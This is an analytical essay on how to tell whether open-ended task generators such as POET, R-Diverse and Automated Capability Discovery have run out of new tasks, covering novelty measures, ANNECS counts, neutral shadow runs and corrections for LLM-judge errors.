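| Agent | Flat ground: score → profile | Gentle slope: score → profile | Stumps: score → profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 → 0.50 | 290 → 0.25 | 20 → −0.50 |
| B | 280 → 0.25 | 295 → 0.50 | 110 → 0.00 |
| C | 240 → 0.00 | 230 → 0.00 | 90 → −0.25 |
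| D | 180 → −0.25 | 170 → −0.25 | 150 → 0.25 |
| E | 90 → −0.50 | 80 → −0.50 | 260 → 0.50 |

The slope swaps agents A and B and leaves the rest in place, so its distance from flat ground is $\sqrt{0.25^2+0.25^2}\approx 0.35$. The stumps nearly reverse the order. Their distance from flat ground is

$$\sqrt{1^2+0.25^2+0.25^2+0.5^2+1^2}\approx 1.54,$$

close to the maximum of 1.58 for five agents. PATA-EC thus treats the slope as a minor variation and the stumps as something new.

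PATA-EC is more general than the hand-made measure, but on the original courses POET needed 82.4% more training steps with it to reach the same variety and difficulty. The comparison favored the hand-made measure, because the designers had built it for exactly those courses. PATA-EC's generality let Enhanced POET use a much richer encoding, in which a small neural network generates the terrain and no obvious hand-made measure exists.

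PATA-EC cannot distinguish between tasks that every agent fails. Suppose the generator proposes two courses, one with a wide chasm and one with a high wall, and all five agents score below 50 on both. Clipping raises all ten scores to 50, so the agents tie on each course. If tied agents share the average rank, each course's profile is five zeros and the distance between the two is zero, although the chasm requires a long jump and the wall a climb. An easy downhill course on which every agent scores above 300 also gets five zeros. Removing the clipping would not help, because the ranks would then reflect chance differences between failures.

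Enhanced POET discards courses that are too hard or too easy before it ranks the rest by novelty, but a capability limit can still be mistaken for a lack of novelty. When agents stop improving, the filter discards every course beyond their abilities, and the agents are likely to rank on the surviving courses much as they did on earlier ones. Fewer courses then count as novel, even though many kinds of course remain.

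The number of different agents also limits what PATA-EC can distinguish. Without ties, five agents allow 120 orderings, but two agents allow only two. If the agents become alike, or if one agent is best at everything, courses that require different skills get similar profiles. Profiles also get longer as the archive gains agents, which tends to increase the distances between them. Novelty scores from different times are therefore comparable only if the system recomputes them with the same agents.

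### Comparing the skill required

A system with only one solver cannot rank solvers, although it could use saved earlier versions of that solver as extra ones. Another option is to compare tasks by what a solver would have to do. *VisualSphinx* (2025), which generates visual logic puzzles, removes duplicate puzzle rules before it draws any pictures. It argues that comparing the pictures would discard valid puzzles that are not redundant. *R-Diverse* compares mathematics questions by the computer programs that would solve them.

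R-Diverse started from a problem in R-Zero. Measured by solution programs, R-Zero's questions became more repetitive during training, both within each iteration and across iterations, even though its falling repetition penalty suggested that they were becoming more varied. The paper divides this diversity illusion into a local form, in which the generator returns to questions from earlier batches, and a surface form, in which it rewords questions that need the same reasoning. *G-Zero* (2026) still uses a penalty like R-Zero's, applying BLEU within each batch.

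Some of the generated questions clearly differ only on the surface. Three ask, in slightly different words, for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. Two others ask how many ways a row of houses can be painted so that neighbours differ in colour, one with 10 houses and 3 colours and the other with 20 houses and 10 colours. The answer to both is $k(k-1)^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of houses and $k$ the number of colours.

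To catch such repeats, R-Diverse has a code-writing model turn each question into a short Python function. The model must make the numbers arguments of the function, replace names such as "apples" with neutral variables, and leave out comments. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits should then produce almost the same function as one about cars and motorcycles. A second model turns each function into an embedding, and R-Diverse compares the embeddings by cosine similarity. The measure still depends on an encoder and thresholds, but it compares how questions are solved instead of how they are worded.

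R-Diverse uses this comparison in two penalties. One covers the current batch, as in R-Zero. The other compares each new question with a memory of all earlier questions that passed the difficulty filter:

$$P=0.5\,[\,m_{\max}-0.5\,]_+ +0.5\,[\,m_{\text{mean}}-0.25\,]_+ .$$

Here $m_{\max}$ is the question's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the memory, $m_{\text{mean}}$ is its average similarity to the whole memory, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. The first term discourages copies, and the second discourages questions in a crowded region even if they aren't copies. An exact copy of an old question from an uncrowded region loses 0.25. If half of the solver's answers agree on it, its difficulty reward is 0.5, so it keeps 0.25. A completely new question on which three-quarters of the answers agree earns the same amount (before the penalty for repetition in the batch).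 Repeating a question of suitable difficulty can therefore earn a higher reward than inventing one that is too easy or too hard.

Comparing tasks by their code also leads to errors. Three questions that the paper presents as structurally identical ask for the smallest $n$ such that $n$, $n+1$ and $n+2$ are divisible by three given numbers. For 3, 4 and 5, the answer is 3, which is obvious at a glance, but for 3, 5 and 7 it is 54, which takes some work to find. The programs would be nearly the same. Code can also hide differences in the insight a person would need, because many "find the smallest integer" questions reduce to a loop that tries each integer in turn. The paper warns that code may be a poor intermediary in fields that are hard to formalize.

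### R-Diverse over five iterations

R-Diverse kept improving for longer than R-Zero. Two base models were trained with each method, and the scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. With the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three iterations and fell back to 42.9 after five, while R-Diverse reached 52.6. With the 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero peaked early and ended at 53.1, and R-Diverse reached 56.5.

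Removing either main component from the smaller model's training made the result worse. The average was 49.6 without the memory (both its penalty and the replay of old questions to the solver) and 50.5 without the code comparison. Either component alone seems to prevent most of R-Zero's decline. It is less certain which one helps more, because scores on AIME 2025, one of the seven benchmarks, jumped from 2.2 after iteration two to 16.0 after iteration four, which alone moves the average by about two points.

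The paper also used GPT-4o to check whether each new question duplicated any of its three nearest neighbours in the memory. For R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. For R-Diverse, it fell from 59% to 53%, even though a growing memory makes a match more likely. The contrast is informative, but the percentages depend on a definition of "duplicate" so broad that it would cover most problems in a good textbook chapter. GPT-4o had instructions to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same technique, such as modular arithmetic, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt.

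This variety would not help if the generator achieved it by writing easier questions. In the paper's check, every version of the solver answered 200 R-Diverse questions sampled from each iteration, with GPT-4o's answers taken as correct. These are some of the pass rates, in per cent.

| Questions from iteration | Base model | Solver after iteration 1 | Solver after iteration 5 | Solver the generator trained against |
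|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 60.5 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 44.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 50.5 |
| 3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 50.5 | 47.0 |

The last column stays close to the target of one half, so only the fixed solvers show whether difficulty changed. The solver from the first iteration scores 55.0% on the first set and 41.0% on the fifth, a drop of nearly three standard errors. As with R-Zero, practice on the first set may have widened that gap. The base model's drop of 8.5 points is only about 1.7 standard errors. Still, every version of the solver did worse on the fifth set than on the first, so matching GPT-4o's answers very probably became harder.

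A lower pass rate does not necessarily mean that the questions are mathematically deeper, because GPT-4o's mistakes and unanswerable questions also lower it. One first-iteration example in the paper asks for the smallest $n$ such that $n^2$ has twice as many divisors as $n$. No such $n$ exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors. If the share of such questions grew, pass rates would fall without any useful increase in difficulty.

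The table also doesn't show whether the later questions were new in kind. A generator that added one more condition to the same template in every iteration could produce the same falling scores. The table covers only R-Diverse, so it doesn't show whether the diversity penalties caused the added difficulty. R-Zero's questions had also become harder for a fixed solver over three rounds. The solver's scores were still rising on most sets when the run ended, so the experiment never reached a plateau, where it would be necessary to distinguish a capability limit from an exhausted task space.

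### When a plateau in novelty is informative

A plateau in measured novelty is evidence of exhaustion only if the measure would have kept rising with a continued supply of new tasks. An operator can check this by adding outside tasks known to be different, such as human-written problems on a topic missing from the archive. If the filter rejects them, or the diversity score barely moves, the measure can no longer detect new tasks. The operator can also add old tasks with the names and numbers changed, which a sound measure should not count as new.

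The pattern should also hold when the settings change. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared a fixed prompt with one that evolves during the run, and counted clusters of similar outputs. When a cluster needed at least five members, the evolving prompt produced more clusters (17.7 versus 11.0). When a cluster needed only three, the fixed prompt produced more (32.7 versus 19.7), probably because the finer setting split its repetitive output into many small groups. The choice of encoder may matter less. *InfoSynth* (2026) found that changing the encoder changed the size of its novelty and diversity scores but not the ranking of the datasets.

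A measure that a generator is trained to improve is poor evidence about that generator. R-Zero's penalty improved while its questions grew more repetitive, and R-Diverse's code similarity is low partly because its training rewarded low similarity. An operator needs at least one measure that is not part of the reward and that compares new tasks with the whole archive. This measure should use samples of equal size, so that growth of the archive is not mistaken for repetition.

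For PATA-EC and similar measures, the solvers' scores on recent tasks must also be spread out. If most scores are at the clipping bounds, a low novelty score reflects the solvers more than the tasks. It helps to log rejections for difficulty separately from rejections for similarity. If the generator keeps proposing harder tasks that are rejected only because no solver can pass them, it has not run out of proposals, although some of those tasks may be impossible.

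## Counting tasks that are both new and eventually solved

*Enhanced POET* introduced a measure called the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). An obstacle course adds one to the total if it was new to the agents when the system created it and an agent later solved it. A novelty filter, by contrast, is applied before anyone knows whether a task will be solved. While ANNECS keeps rising, the system has probably not run out of new tasks. If it stops rising, the cause is less clear, because the system may have stopped creating new tasks or the agents may be failing to solve them.

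### How POET produces courses and agents

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* pairs every obstacle course with its own agent, a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker. A run starts with flat ground and an untrained agent. In each iteration, POET trains every agent a little further on its own course. At regular intervals, it creates new courses by copying ones whose agents score at least 200 and changing the copies at random, for example by making the stumps taller. Each copy starts with its parent's agent. Under a rule called the minimal criterion, POET discards the changed course as too hard if that agent scores below 50 on it, and as too easy if the agent scores above 300. POET admits the most novel of the remaining courses and retires the oldest ones when the population is full.

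POET also tries agents on one another's courses and replaces an agent when another one does better. In one run, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without standing up. A copy of it moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand and jump. POET then moved the improved agent back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the shuffling agent after the same amount of training. With transfers switched off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest class. An agent that seems stuck may therefore need a skill that another agent has yet to learn, so a course can go unsolved for a long time before it is counted as solved.

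### The two conditions

To count towards ANNECS, a course must pass the minimal criterion against every agent from the run so far, including archived ones. The reasoning is that if existing agents can already solve everything the system generates, it has produced nothing meaningfully new. The system must also eventually solve the course, so that it gets no credit for impossible ones. The minimal criterion alone would not exclude these, because agents earn points for distance. An agent could score above 50 on a course with an uncrossable gap near the end by stopping at the edge.

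Neither condition compares the courses themselves. A course counts as new if the existing agents find it moderately difficult, which depends on how broad their skills are. In Enhanced POET, the agents' skills are narrow. Agents from the first 80 courses of one run did poorly on most courses other than their own, including earlier ones. A fairly small change to the terrain may therefore be enough to make a course count as new. If one agent could cross almost any terrain, a course with the same change would be too easy to count, and the total would stop rising even though the agents had improved.

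The count also depends on the thresholds. In the original POET, an agent solves a course by finishing it with at least 230 points, but a course is too easy only if an agent scores above 300. A course that an old agent can already finish with 250 points would therefore immediately count as both solved and not too easy.

### Original and Enhanced POET over 60,000 iterations

*Enhanced POET* used ANNECS to compare the original system with its successor. The enhanced system replaces the original's hand-picked terrain parameters with a small neural network, a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that maps horizontal position to ground height. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so the terrain can keep getting more intricate. An enhanced run had 40 active courses and took about 12 days on 750 processor cores to complete 60,000 iterations. The published curves are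 medians of five runs.

The two systems' totals were similar at first, but the original system's levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced system's total kept rising almost linearly to the end, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. *Enhanced POET* attributes the plateau to the old encoding running out of new tasks, and *SPADE* (2026) summarizes the wider literature similarly.

That is plausible, but the experiment changed the algorithm and the encoding together. The enhanced system used PATA-EC to measure novelty and a stricter rule for transferring agents. Separate tests of these two changes on the old encoding make the encoding the likelier cause. With the stricter transfer rule, POET reached the same variety and difficulty as before with about 80% of the computation. PATA-EC only increased the computation needed to reach that level. However, the results of these tests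 are shares of courses at each level of difficulty, not ANNECS. The experiment did not include a full-length run of the new algorithm with the old encoding for comparison.

Even if the encoding was responsible, it had probably not run out of courses. It allowed stumps up to 5 units high, gaps up to 10 units wide and roughness up to 10. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* charted 18 solved courses from runs of up to 25,200 iterations, on scales that ended at 3, 8 and 8 for these features. Harder courses were available, but perhaps no walker of that size could have crossed them. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to plateau once the agent can solve all possible terrains. The original system may have plateaued earlier, once it had covered the terrains its agents could learn to cross.

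### Why the enhanced system slowed down

*Enhanced POET* attributes the slowdown after 30,000 iterations to longer training, not to a shortage of new courses. A course can produce offspring only once its agent has reached the required score, which takes longer as the courses become harder. The paper still predicts that the total will eventually level off, because such a simple world has a limited number of courses that the walker could physically cross.

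The paper marks the supporting data as "not shown". The closest published figures come from the original POET, where agents needed an average of 638 iterations to solve a "challenging" course, 1,180 for a "very challenging" one and 2,178 for an "extremely challenging" one. But these figures are for the old encoding, cover only courses that POET solved, and group the courses by difficulty instead of by when they appeared. They also give the time to solve a course, not the time until it could produce offspring.

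Plotting ANNECS against the total number of optimization steps instead of iterations would change little in POET, because every active agent gets one training step per iteration. Once 40 courses are active, each iteration takes about 40 steps plus those for transfers, so the curve would bend in roughly the same place.

A more useful plot would show how many steps each agent needed to reach the reproduction threshold against the iteration in which its course appeared. If the paper's account is right, the number of steps should rise as growth in the total slows. The plot would have to include agents that never reached the threshold, since leaving them out would make the later courses look easier than they were.

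Plotting ANNECS against the number of courses that have become parents could test whether waiting explains the whole slowdown. A course becomes a possible parent when its agent reaches the threshold. If the plot is a straight line, each parent is as productive as before, and only the wait has grown. If it also bends, mutated copies must be more often failing the minimal criterion, ranking too low on novelty, or going unsolved.

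Delayed counting is unlikely to explain the bend at 30,000 iterations. Agents may not have had time to solve the last courses of a run, which would make the end of the curve too low. But if the hardest courses take around 2,000 iterations to solve, this would affect only the last few thousand iterations.

Longer training times would not rule out a capability limit either, because they would appear both if the courses were getting steadily harder and if the agents were close to the hardest courses they could learn.

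### The same curve from two causes

In an example with invented numbers, two systems each run for four periods. In system A, the generator runs out of new courses, and the agents solve every course it produces. In system B, the generator produces 40 new courses in every period, but the agents solve fewer and fewer of them.

| Period | A: new courses | A: solved | B: new courses | B: solved | ANNECS, both systems |
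|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 65 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 65 |

ANNECS stops at 65 in both systems, but B has also produced 95 new courses that no agent has solved. ANNECS excludes these because they may be impossible. Reporting the number of unsolved courses next to the ANNECS total would distinguish A from B. In POET, the record would also need to show how many courses the minimal criterion had removed as too hard, because the number of unsolved courses alone would understate the problem.

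Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, provide evidence that the agents' limits can slow the growth in the number of new, solved tasks. They ran Enhanced POET with two sizes of agent and compared both with ATEP, their own version, in which the agents' networks can grow. All used the CPPN encoding, with 20 active courses instead of 40. Agents with two hidden layers of 20 units solved fewer than 80 courses in total. Agents with 40 units per layer, the size used in the original experiments, solved many more but slowed down after about 13,000 iterations. The best version of ATEP kept solving new courses at a steady rate. New, solvable courses must therefore have remained in the encoding when the 40-unit agents slowed down.

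Nasir and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the limited capacity of fixed networks. The gap between the two fixed sizes supports the idea that size matters, but the comparison with ATEP does not, because the best version of ATEP generally had fewer nodes than the 40-unit agents. ATEP also trains its agents with a different algorithm, transfers them differently and evaluates many more of them, so better training could explain its steadier rate. The exact position of the bend is also uncertain, because each system was run only twice.

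### Later versions of the count

ANNECS can also keep rising when little is new. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) object that it does not measure how novel or interesting a task is. In their system, a language model writes tasks as code for a simulated robot. Such a generator could keep producing learnable but pointless variations, like kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Their version, ANNECS-OMNI, adds the third condition that a language model must judge the task interesting compared with those already solved.

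Over five runs, OMNI-EPIC reached a higher ANNECS-OMNI score than two reduced versions, one without the archive and one without the request for interesting tasks. Its score was still rising when the computing budget ran out, and Faldor and colleagues conclude that it kept creating meaningfully new tasks "without stagnation". But the runs were short. In the one they describe in detail, the agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system rejected another as uninteresting. The original POET also scored about as high as its successor early on, so a rising score in a short run is weak evidence about what happens later.

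The comparison also somewhat favours the full system, because OMNI-EPIC already uses a language model to reject uninteresting tasks, and ANNECS-OMNI applies nearly the same test. The count of solved tasks is also uncertain, because generated code checks whether each task is solved, and its results agreed with human judges in 72.7% of cases. But the archive keeps failed tasks, so they can be counted too. In the run described above, they made up 6 of the 22 tasks attempted.

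In *LLM-POET*, Aki, Ikeda and colleagues (2024) replaced the CPPN in Enhanced POET with a language model that draws courses for soft robots, and kept the rest of the algorithm the same. The language model produced 97 distinct courses and the CPPNs 95, but this similarity means little because the schedule created one course in each of 100 rounds. Rather than rely on the counts, they compared the agent from each course with the best of five agents trained on that course alone. The average advantage was 1.11 points with the language model and 0.83 with CPPNs, each with an uncertainty of 0.42, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, the design is cleaner than that of the original comparison because only the source of the courses changed.

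### Comparing a run with chance

A count does not show how much novelty would have appeared without any selection of tasks or agents. Researchers in artificial life, who study evolution in simulated worlds, have long used a control to estimate this. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) uses the control in its evolutionary activity statistics, which track components such as genotypes in a simulation or families of species in the fossil record. For a task generator, the components could be types of task.

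Each component $i$ has a counter $a_i(t)$, which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. The diversity $D(t)$ is the number of components present. Two averages then describe how long components last and how many recent ones have proved themselves:

$$\bar A(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_i a_i(t),\qquad A_{\text{new}}(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_{i:\,a_0\le a_i(t)\le a_1} a_i(t).$$

Mean activity, $\bar A$, is the average age of the components. New activity, $A_{\text{new}}$, includes only components aged between $a_0$ and $a_1$, a narrow band just above the age at which survival starts to suggest that a component is useful. A system has unbounded activity if new activity stays positive and diversity keeps growing. Its activity is bounded if new activity stays positive but diversity and mean activity stop growing. Bedau and colleagues found unbounded growth in the fossil record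 but not in Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate.

The threshold $a_0$ comes from a neutral shadow, a parallel run without selection. The shadow matches each agent's birth or death in Echo with one of its own and uses the same mutation rate. But it picks parents at random, so a genotype that lasts there does so by luck. Researchers set $a_0$ at the age beyond which survival in the real run is more likely to reflect usefulness than chance.

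*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Other studies of Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem, had used an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals, but comparison with the shadow run gave a threshold of 50. Between 10 and 50, the real run and the shadow run looked nearly the same, so using the lower threshold meant attributing to selection many results that chance produced about as often.

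A shadow run could follow the real run's schedule but choose parent tasks and accepted tasks at random, ignoring the solver's results. Comparing the two runs would require a novelty measure that does not depend on the solver. If both stopped finding new tasks at about the same point, the solver would be an unlikely cause, and the remaining possible causes would be the task space, the generator or the novelty measure. If the shadow run kept finding new tasks after the real run had stopped, the task space would not be exhausted, although the additional tasks could be trivial or impossible.

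Nasir and colleagues ran a partial control of this kind. In one variant of ATEP, agents moved between courses at random, and ANNECS was so low that the researchers stopped the run early to save computation. This suggests that ANNECS depends heavily on how the system chooses transfers, but the experiment does not test how it chooses tasks.

*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) points out that full shadow runs are difficult to build because the researcher has to find every point at which selection acts. It also warns that mean activity can grow without anything new happening. Suppose a generator uses ten types of task. It regularly replaces nine of them, so that their age is always 5, and keeps the tenth from the start. The mean age is 14.5 at step 100 and 24.5 at step 200. The median stays at 5, which is one reason to use it instead, but it also grows if more than half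 the types are permanent.

Dolson and colleagues propose a simpler filter, which keeps only lineages that still have descendants after a set number of generations. They then measure change since the last measurement, novelty compared with the whole history, complexity, and the diversity of coexisting types. Plotting these separately for a task generator would distinguish cases that ANNECS does not separate. In a novelty-seeking phase, novelty would continue while complexity levelled off. A generator that cycled through old tasks would show continued change but no novelty.

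According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), such statistics can cover only the kinds of entities that someone has specified in advance. If an operator classifies courses by their obstacles, for example, the statistics will miss a course that is new because the walker must carry something across it. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) still considers activity statistics the best available test, although researchers rarely use them. It adds that the statistics do not show whether new activity builds on earlier innovations or merely recombines them.

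## What a steady rate of accepted tasks shows

A system that searches for a model's abilities can track its discovery rate. Unlike ANNECS, it can count tasks the solver fails, because failures are informative too. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) let GPT-4o test itself for 5,000 rounds, and the novelty filter was still accepting about 20% of proposals at the end. They concluded that the search had not fully uncovered what GPT-4o could do. That is probably true, but the 20% is weak evidence for it, because they did not measure how often the filter accepts a repeat.

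### How Automated Capability Discovery works

In Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), the generator (called the "scientist" in the paper) writes each task as a short Python program containing two instances of the task, instructions for the solver (the "subject") and a scoring function. In one trivial example, the solver must repeat "Hello, world!" exactly, and the function compares its answer with that string. For tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a short story, the function uses GPT-4o to judge whether the answer succeeds.

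In each round, the generator is given the code of one archived task that the solver passed, along with summaries of several others, and proposes a different task. ACD tries the proposal on the solver and gives the generator the result. The generator can then revise the task up to five times to fix mistakes or adjust the difficulty. It may keep a valid task even if the solver fails it.

As in AC/DC, the novelty filter combines a similarity search with a language model's judgment. The search finds each proposed task's five nearest neighbours in the archive, and GPT-4o compares the task with them to judge whether it is "interestingly new". GPT-4o did this in every experiment, whichever model wrote the tasks.

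When GPT-4o tested itself, the filter accepted 1,330 of 5,000 tasks, or 27%. A clustering algorithm sorted the accepted tasks into 25 groups, ranging from logic puzzles and debugging to recipes and contract drafting. The run cost about $450, or 34 cents per accepted task. Since the discovery rate averaged 27%, it must have been higher before it fell to 20%. If the decline was linear, the rate started at about 33%. Lu and colleagues call the decline "very gradual" and take it as a sign that new tasks keep emerging.

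### How many accepted tasks are new

Suppose a careful person would call a share $x$ of the proposals new. The filter accepts a share $a$ of these, and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the repeats. The discovery rate is then

$$r = a\,x + f\,(1-x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{r-f}{a-f}.$$

This correction comes from the study of medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it whenever a language model does the judging, and shows that the raw rate is too high when the true share is low.

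If the filter accepts 90% of new tasks and 15% of repeats, a discovery rate of 20% means that only about 7% of proposals are new. Out of 100 proposals, the filter accepts 6 new tasks and 14 repeats. Even after the generator had produced its last new task, the discovery rate would not fall below 15%.

| Repeats wrongly accepted | Proposals that are new | Accepted tasks that are new |
|---|---|---|
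| 0% | 22% | 100% |
| 5% | 18% | 79% |
| 10% | 13% | 56% |
| 15% | 7% | 30% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

All five rows assume a discovery rate of 20% and a filter that accepts 90% of new tasks. In the last row, the generator has completely run out of new tasks, but the discovery rate is still 20%.

False acceptances also make a decline look smaller than it is. If the filter accepted 15% of repeats and rejected 10% of new tasks, a fall in the discovery rate from 33% to 20% would mean that the share of new proposals fell from 24% to 7%. A filter can also be too strict. If it accepted no repeats but only half of the new tasks, a discovery rate of 20% would mean that 40% of the proposals were new. Lu and colleagues' conclusion could therefore be too weak as well as too strong.

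### What is known about the filter's errors

Lu and colleagues ran a human survey, but they did not ask participants whether ACD's tasks were new. Participants saw the description of one task, its instructions and GPT-4o's answer. They judged whether the task made sense, how difficult it was, whether GPT-4o had succeeded and whether the result surprised them. They considered 92.2% of the tasks valid. Their judgments of success agreed fairly well with ACD's scoring, with an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 accounts for both false positives and missed positives, and 1 is perfect). Participants did not see the neighbouring tasks, so they could not have recognized a repeat.

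Dai and colleagues asked three experts to review 47 tasks generated by AC/DC and 49 tasks from standard benchmarks. The experts rated 69% of the generated tasks as unlike standard benchmarks, compared with 10% of the benchmark tasks. This shows that the generator was not simply copying benchmarks, but 47 near-copies of one unusual task would also have scored well.

Research suggests that language models tend to overrate the novelty of research ideas. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models compared ideas with related earlier work and rated them on a five-point scale. They mostly chose the third and fourth points and rarely called anything "not novel". *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that models rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while experts sharply disagreed. The models came closer to the experts when asked specifically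 how narrow a question was. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that verdicts were unstable when the prompt's wording changed, for example when it left out the criteria for novelty. ACD used a single wording throughout. None of these results gives an error rate for ACD, because they concern research ideas rather than test tasks.

The nearest available figure for the filter's accuracy comes from a similar task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell if two points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If ACD's filter were equally accurate, it would wrongly accept 13% of repeats, and 8.5% of the final proposals would be new.

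That calculation also shows how many labelled examples an operator would need. With only 70 similar pairs, the true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 23%. At a discovery rate of 20%, the share of new proposals could then be anywhere from about 15% to zero. A weaker filter would need even more examples. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected estimate grows with the inverse square of $a-f$, so halving that gap quadruples the variance.

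To calibrate ACD's filter, people would have to compare a sample of proposals, including rejected ones, with the whole archive and not just the five neighbours, because the encoder may have missed the task that a proposal repeats. The filter could also become worse at recognizing repeats during a run, because a growing archive contains more tasks that could take the five places.

A task also counts as new if it is new to the archive, so the filter can accept every well-known puzzle once. Lu and colleagues highlight that GPT-4o solved a 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle that they could not find online. But the riddle they print in full has 15 clues, which match those of the famous zebra puzzle from 1962, including the cigarette brands. Accepting well-known puzzles is reasonable for building a varied archive, but a solver may pass them from memory.

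### When difficulty and success count as novelty

ACD's filter tests for more than novelty. Its prompt lists difficulty and whether the solver succeeded as factors, along with the subject area and the capability. The text the encoder uses to find neighbours also includes an estimate of difficulty and the solver's result.

Suppose the solver can fill in a magic square with three rows but not one with four. A report on capabilities should record both results, because together they locate a limit, but someone who wants to know whether the generator still has new kinds of task would count the two squares as one kind. Results can also differ by chance. A task counts as passed if the solver succeeds in at least three of five attempts, so if the solver has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, two copies of the same task will get different results half the time.

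However, the effect on the total seems to be small. Lu and colleagues repeated the 5,000 rounds with a much weaker solver, Llama3-8B. The cluster success rates imply that Llama3-8B failed 25% of the accepted tasks, compared with 11% for GPT-4o. If failures made the filter much more likely to accept a task, the total should have risen clearly, but it rose only from 1,330 to 1,395.

Errors in the recorded results are a bigger problem for anyone looking for a capability limit. In the human survey, participants' estimates of GPT-4o's success fell steeply as tasks became more difficult, while the success rate from ACD's scoring hardly changed. A solver could therefore reach its limit without ACD's log showing it. In one example from Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object given three views of it. The front view is 7 units high (a square of 4 with a triangle of 3 on top), but the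 side view is 5 units high, so no such object exists. GPT-4o described a pyramid, and ACD's scoring counted the answer as a success.

### The same solver with a different generator

The number of accepted tasks depends far more on the generator than on the solver. Lu and colleagues also ran ACD with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the generator and kept GPT-4o as the solver and novelty filter.

| Generator | Solver | Accepted of 5,000 | Clusters | Tasks per cluster |
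|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 (27%) | 25 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 (28%) | 27 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 (57%) | 46 | 62 |

Switching to a much weaker solver changed the count by 5%, while switching the generator more than doubled it. Each row is a single run, but a doubling is too large to be chance. GPT-4o has the same abilities whichever model tests it, so the count does not measure how many abilities it has.

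The higher number of clusters adds little to this, because more tasks allow more clusters. The clustering algorithm required at least 16 tasks per cluster, and all three runs averaged between 52 and 62.

Part of the difference could come from the filter, which may wrongly accept more repeats from one generator because of its style. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that applying the same error rates to two models can reverse their ranking. With the illustrative rates above, new tasks would make up 15% of GPT-4o's proposals and 57% of Claude's. For the two shares to be equal, the filter would have to accept about half of Claude's repeats, compared with 15% of GPT-4o's. Such a large difference seems unlikely, so Claude probably did produce more new tasks, though not necessarily twice as many.

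A low task count doesn't necessarily mean that a generator can invent only a few tasks. When Dai and colleagues replaced AC/DC's 72-billion-parameter generator with a newer 235-billion-parameter model, the system produced 555 tasks instead of more than 1,000. The count fell because the newer model often hit the limit on output length before it had finished writing a task.

### Recombined themes

Many of Claude's tasks appear to combine a limited set of themes. Nine of the 46 cluster names contain "quantum", and another 24 contain "AI". These 33 clusters hold 70% of the accepted tasks. The names pair "quantum-inspired" with language, cognition, music, narrative, ecosystems and art. Music appears in three clusters, with AI, quantum ideas and mathematics respectively, whereas GPT-4o's own tasks have only one music cluster.

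A generator can sustain a high discovery rate for a long time by recombining the same themes. With only 25 themes, it can form 300 pairs and 2,300 triples. If a filter accepts each combination as new, it will accept 2,600 tasks without the generator using a twenty-sixth theme.

The cluster names do not show how many of the tasks are mere recombinations. GPT-4o wrote the names, in at most ten words each, and they may make the tasks in a cluster seem more alike than they are. A combination can be a worthwhile test, because a model may handle two skills separately and fail when a task requires both, but it adds little if the result was predictable from tasks already in the archive.

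The results suggest that many of these combinations were not very revealing. GPT-4o's success rate was between 75% and 100% in each of Claude's clusters. When GPT-4o generated the tasks, its success rate fell to 55% on advanced mathematics and 70% on puzzles. Claude's run had more than twice as many tasks, but none of its clusters was as hard for GPT-4o as those two. Lenient scoring may explain some of the difference, since designs for imaginary languages and ecosystems are hard to mark.

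Lu and colleagues acknowledge the generator's influence, attributing Claude's unusual tasks to its "creative personality." They recommend using several generators together because different models probe the same solver differently. On their map of embeddings, Claude's tasks broadly cover the regions that GPT-4o's tasks occupy and extend beyond them. The map supports their conclusion better than the 20% does. If a second generator finds acceptable tasks outside the first one's range, the first had not covered the task space, whatever its discovery rate. Swapping generators can also serve as a check in other systems.

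### Three short runs from different seeds

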